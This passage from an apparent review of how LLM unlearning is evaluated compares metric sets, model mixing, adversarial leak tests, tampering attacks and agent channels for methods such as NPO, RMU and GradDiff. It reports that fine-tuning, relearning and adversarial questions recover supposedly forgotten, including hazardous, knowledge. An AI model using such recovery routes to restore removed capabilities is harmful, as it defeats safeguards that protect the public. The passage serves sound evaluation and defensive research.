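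Researchers also need to be careful about dividing a concept only after their metrics have disagreed. Cronbach and Meehl allow this but require new data to test the revised theory, because an explanation designed around a result will almost always fit it. The over-unlearning account of TOFU has this weakness, and the multimodal results from Chen and colleagues only partly tested that account. A stronger test would be to predict which methods will change rank when researchers stop unlearning earlier.

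The defence is also inconsistent with naming one overall winner. If the parts are separate, any composite score needs a justification for how it weights them. Some composites rank several methods above the retain model, which those methods are supposed to imitate.

Taken to its extreme, the defence would mean that every metric defines its own property. Campbell and Fiske attribute a view like this to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who wrote in 1927 that, strictly speaking, different measuring operations need different names. They reject it for psychology and ask for some agreement between independent methods, though not a perfect match. If unlearning metrics can't meet even that standard, a developer who ranks methods by one metric learns only how they score on that metric.

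## Which set of metrics should a study report?

An early warning against relying on one score came from a model meant to forget Harry Potter. The model did well on familiarity, a score its developers had devised to measure forgetting. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applied a wider set of tests and found that the model answered questions about the books roughly as well as the original model did, and that its hidden states held comparable knowledge. It had also lost knowledge of related subjects that it should have kept.

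Researchers have since proposed several broader ways to score a method. Three of them differ in the access they need and in what they miss:

| Set | Needs | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation, privacy and utility (Dorna and colleagues) | Outputs and token probabilities; for privacy, also a retain model and fresh text of the same kind | Remaining answers, over-unlearning, general damage, gibberish | Knowledge that stays in the hidden states but doesn't reach the output |
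| The same, with the depth score added to privacy (Lee, Kim and Jo) | All of the above, plus the weights | Facts that the original model can recover from the hidden states | Knowledge spread over long passages (untested) |
| Extraction strength at equal utility (Wang and colleagues) | Weights before and after unlearning | How much a method forgets for a fixed loss of other knowledge | Over-unlearning, gibberish, facts behind a small change of wording |

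The depth score takes less compute than it seems to, because measurements involving the retain model can be saved and reused for every unlearned model. It can't detect over-unlearning, so Lee, Kim and Jo advise testers to check utility too. But utility isn't a reliable sign of over-unlearning. In the TOFU comparison by Dorna and colleagues, NPO kept 99% of its utility but scored 0.06 for privacy. If the goal is to match the retain model, a study also needs membership inference.

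### Comparing methods at equal utility

A method that forgets more usually also damages more, so two methods are hard to rank when one wins on forgetting and the other on utility. Wang and colleagues avoid choosing a weight for each. They bring every method to about the same utility and then compare only the forgetting. Their procedure, called model mixing, has five steps:

1. Measure the original model's extraction strength on retained questions that the unlearning method did not train on. For Llama-2-7B this was 0.83.
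2. Set a floor. Wang and colleagues chose 90% of that score for Llama-2-7B, or about 0.745, and 95% for the smaller Phi-1.5.
3. Blend the original weights $\theta_0$ with the unlearned weights $\theta_u$:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_u$$

4. Find the largest $\alpha$ that keeps the blended model above the floor. The search starts at 0.5, moves to 0.75 if that blend passes or to 0.25 if it fails, and keeps halving the remaining interval.
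5. Measure the blended model's extraction strength on the forget set. Lower is better.

If a weight is 0.2 in the original model and 0.6 in the unlearned one, it becomes 0.3 in the mixed model when $\alpha$ is 0.25. The search works only if retained knowledge falls fairly steadily as $\alpha$ rises, and Wang and colleagues found that it generally does. They prefer mixing weights to tuning each method's settings towards the same utility, because small changes in the settings could alter a model's behaviour abruptly and every new setting requires another unlearning run.

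The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B on TOFU. KL is the variant of gradient ascent from the multimodal comparison.

| Method | 1% to forget (rank) | 5% to forget (rank) | 10% to forget (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.03 (1) | 0.34 (3) | 0.10 (1) |
| KL | 0.05 (2) | 0.10 (1) | 0.28 (2) |
| Gradient ascent | 0.13 (3) | 0.70 (6) | 0.49 (4) |
| Refusal training | 0.24 (4) | 0.55 (5) | 0.74 (5) |
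| NPO | 0.25 (5) | 0.11 (2) | 0.37 (3) |
| RMU | 0.51 (6) | 0.40 (4) | 0.75 (6) |
| *Original model* | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Gradient ascent shows why the adjustment matters. Before mixing, it reduced extraction strength on the forget set to near zero, but it damaged the model's knowledge of the retain set just as much. On the 5% task, once the model has to keep most of its other knowledge, gradient ascent lowers the forget-set score only from 0.77 to 0.70.

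Equal utility doesn't produce a stable ranking of methods, though. The rank correlation calculated from the table is 0.83 between the 1% and 10% tasks, but only 0.20 between the 1% and 5% tasks. Changing the base model matters at least as much. The correlation between the rankings for Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B ranges from 0.14 to 0.37, depending on the task.

Utility is also only roughly equal across the blended models. On the 10% task, the blended Llama models' retained scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.79, so at least one was well below the floor. This may be because the search, as printed, returns the last blend it tried, whether or not that blend passed.

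Dorna and colleagues confirmed that extraction strength is a good metric, but they object to using it alone because nobody has shown that it covers every aspect of forgetting. They say it doesn't measure over-unlearning and, when used as a measure of utility, doesn't capture whether the model still writes fluently about the forgotten subject. They add that nobody has settled which metrics researchers may use to choose a configuration, or whether those must differ from the metrics used in the final ranking. They concede that their own comparison has the same problems to a smaller degree.

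These objections apply to the metric, and model mixing also works with other metrics. Mixing needs no retain model, so a study of hazardous knowledge could use it. The study could set the floor at a share of the original model's scores on tests that require written answers, such as GSM8K and IFEval, which showed damage that multiple-choice tests missed. It could report several forgetting scores for each mixed model.

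One drawback is that the blend differs from the model the method produced. Blending moves the weights back towards the original, which may restore some of the hazardous knowledge and leave changes small enough for quantisation to undo. A study that ranks blended models should therefore run its stress tests on the blends too. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could deploy blended models, in which case the blends are the right models to test.

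### Do standard scores predict resistance to attack?

Gupta and colleagues scored six methods on four standard metrics, then tested four of the resulting models with adversarial questions. They left out the two prompt-based methods, SPUL and ICUL, whose forget quality fell almost to zero as the forget set grew. They asked each of the other four models 40 questions about two forgotten authors, in eight adversarial styles. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and they counted any score above 0.2 as a leak.

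| Method | Forget quality (rank) | Model Utility | Truth ratio | Privacy leakage | Answers counted as leaks (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.999 (1) | 0.497 | 0.700 | +4.28 | 74.7% (2) |
| NPO | 0.919 (joint 2) | 0.500 | 0.705 | +29.43 | 72.8% (1) |
| AltPO | 0.919 (joint 2) | 0.484 | 0.734 | −5.41 | 75.3% (3) |
| RMU | 0.765 (4) | 0.495 | 0.683 | −29.93 | 84.3% (4) |
| ICUL | 0.405 (5) | 0.445 | 0.712 | −25.40 | – |
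| SPUL | 0.266 (6) | 0.228 | 0.717 | −22.87 | – |
| *Base model, no unlearning* | – | – | – | – | 87.5% |

The standard scores did not predict how much would leak. SimNPO had nearly perfect forget quality, yet about three-quarters of its answers counted as leaks, and one repeated word for word the birthplace of an author the model was supposed to forget.

The standard scores did better at predicting the order of the four methods, but only because RMU tends to come last. Across the four, the leak ranking has a correlation of 0.63 with forget quality and 0.40 with both the truth ratio and privacy leakage (ranked by distance from zero). Without RMU, the correlation falls to 0 for forget quality and −0.5 for the other two. Model Utility is the only standard score that puts the remaining three methods in the same order as the leak rates, but it doesn't measure forgetting, and a random ordering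 of three methods would match one time in six.

There may be no real order to predict among those three. Their leak rates are within 2.5 points of each other, and each has a margin of error of about ±5 points, probably more because the same 40 questions recur. The order also depends on the style of question. AltPO leaked least of the four methods under one style and most under three others. The methods also tended to leak on different questions, with the question-by-question correlations between their leak scores all below 0.3.

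The leak rates are not fully reliable. One researcher on the study checked ten answers by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. In two of the other three cases, the automatic verdict counted a wrong answer as a leak. One of these answers gave the wrong jobs for a forgotten author's parents but scored 0.739. A model never trained on these authors could make similar plausible guesses. A retain model's leak rate would show how often this happens, but the comparison includes only the base model.

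RMU's last place may depend on the cutoff too. The hand check included three RMU answers, which scored 0.189, 0.213 and 0.214, all very close to 0.2. Three answers are far too few to show how common such scores are, but the ranking should be recalculated with a higher cutoff before anyone concludes that RMU resists attack worst.

Ordinary questions in seven other languages produced far fewer leaks (33 in 1,116 answers), and the methods barely differed. Gupta and colleagues scored these answers by word overlap, so the rates are not directly comparable. Still, researchers who added only translated questions to the standard scores would probably have concluded that all four methods worked.

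*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) gives each method for unlearning hazardous biology knowledge a score that rewards both removing the knowledge and preserving other abilities. It then attacks the models through their inputs and by changing their internals. Every method was vulnerable, including the highest-scoring ones, and fine-tuning was especially effective at restoring the knowledge.

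The same paper gives two reasons for using tests that change a model's internals. One is that people can make such changes if the weights are public or stolen, or if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. The other is that the results may help predict how a model will respond to adversarial prompts that nobody has invented yet. If that is right, these tests are also useful for a model that users can reach only through a company's servers.

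### Unlearning in agents

All these metrics test a model that answers questions directly. Many companies now use models as agents, which work in steps, call tools such as a database search and read the results. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang et al., 2026) tests whether unlearning still works in agents. It places an invented personal detail, such as a date of birth, in the model's weights, its prompt or a store of documents that the model can search. The detail counts as leaked if it appears in any of six channels: the agent's reasoning, its tool calls, the tool results, the retrieved documents, the final answer or a summary.

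When the detail was in the prompt or the document store, it leaked on 22% to 86% of queries, although tests like those in TOFU and MUSE reported no leaks. This reflects the benchmarks' scope more than a fault in them, because they test only what is in the weights, and a method that edits the weights can't delete a document. More worryingly, when the detail was in the weights, Yu and colleagues found that none of the twenty published methods they tried demonstrably removed it. Only a technique that corrupts the input achieved selective forgetting.

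The ranking of methods, including which came first, changed with the base model. It is harder to tell whether the ranking also changes between channels, because the benchmark's main score combines the channels before ranking the methods. StaR, a filter on the agent's reasoning, removed a date of birth from the final answer but left it in the database result. StaR would pass a test of the answer alone, which could change its rank, but the overall leak rate was the same as with no filter.

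Whether a study counts leaks outside the final answer can change which method ranks first. Suppose method A leaks on 5% of queries in the final answer and 60% in the tool results, while method B leaks on the same 20% of queries in both. If the study counts only final answers, A ranks first. If it counts a leak in either channel, A leaks on at least 60% of queries and B on 20%, so B ranks first.

The same issue could arise with hazardous knowledge. An agent that can search scientific papers may find dangerous material regardless of what its weights contain. A study of such an agent should report whether the scores describe the model alone or the whole system, and test the agent with and without its search tools.

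### Routine metric or final audit?

Researchers disagree about when stress tests such as relearning and quantisation are needed. Dorna and colleagues would save them for a final audit before release, because the tests require so much computing and access. Lee, Kim and Jo think the depth score can replace most of these tests. Gupta and colleagues want adversarial tests to accompany the standard scores, though the resources required limited their own tests to the smallest forget set.

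The amount of computation depends on how many models a study tests. The settings that Dorna and colleagues list for their TOFU comparison come to 199 configurations, so relearning every one would take 199 more training runs. Relearning only the chosen configuration of each method would take eight. Their model has only one billion parameters, and an experiment on it takes about 15 minutes on a single processor. Even 199 runs are practical at that size, but they may not be for a large commercial model.

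The ordinary scores may already have eliminated the configurations that best resist relearning, so testing only the eight winners could miss them. A reasonable compromise is to stress-test the best few configurations of each method. Keeping one kind of attack out of tuning would also help, since training can improve a score without making the model forget more, as it did with J-Access.

Lack of access to the weights is the more serious obstacle for outside auditors, who need them to run stress tests or compute the depth score. They can still ask the developer to run relearning and report the results alongside the original model's.

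When a study aims to remove hazardous knowledge from a model with public weights, it should include stress tests such as relearning in its ranking of methods. The goal is to prevent anyone from restoring the capability with modest effort, and relearning tests measure that fairly directly. A study that ranks methods by accuracy on WMDP and mentions relearning only in an appendix does not rank them by how well they meet this goal.

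### A procedure for hazardous knowledge

A study of hazardous knowledge could combine these ideas as follows:

1. **State the goal.** Say who the model has to withstand, what access they have and how much effort they can make.
2. **Choose metrics that fail in different ways.** A reasonable minimum is a multiple-choice test with an option to refuse, written answers without the options shown, accuracy after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, and utility in both formats. Keep some hazardous questions out of tuning. Dorna and colleagues consider it legitimate to tune on TOFU's forget set because that set is everything the model has to forget, but WMDP's questions are only a sample of the dangerous knowledge.
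3. **Include reference models.** The original model shows the score for no forgetting. The original behind a filter shows which metrics reward mere refusal, and a deliberately damaged model shows which ones reward gibberish. If a model pretrained without the hazardous text is available, it can stand in for the missing retain model.
4. **Decide on the comparisons in advance.** Yu and colleagues fixed their statistical tests before the evaluation and corrected for the number of tests. Several training runs per method would also show which gaps are larger than chance.
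5. **Show each score beside the composite, with a range of ranks.** Recalculate the ranking under every choice that a sensible reader might make, and report each method's best and worst place.

The last step can be tried on four methods from the TOFU comparison by Dorna and colleagues. The middle columns give each method's rank among the four when the composite leaves privacy out or includes it, using a harmonic mean or an ordinary average:

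| Method | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility | No privacy, harmonic | No privacy, average | Privacy, harmonic | Privacy, average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1–4 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2–3 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1–4 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2–4 |

GradDiff and SimNPO can each rank anywhere from first to last, so a single ranking of these four would be misleading. AltPO came first in the results of Lee, Kim and Jo, who counted privacy during tuning, so adding those results would widen its range too.

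Stating the goal narrows the ranges considerably. If the aim is to match the retain model, privacy has to count, and SimNPO ranks first under both averages. If the aim is to remove a capability, privacy matters much less, and GradDiff ranks first and AltPO second, with SimNPO and RMU in the last two places.

A study could also reasonably require a minimum level of utility. The 80% cutoff that Dorna and colleagues used when they tested metrics would exclude RMU and also GradDiff, which misses it by 0.01. For removing a capability, the study would then report GradDiff as first or disqualified, AltPO as first or second, SimNPO as second to fourth, and RMU as third, fourth or disqualified. It would also need a column for relearning, and those results could change the order again.
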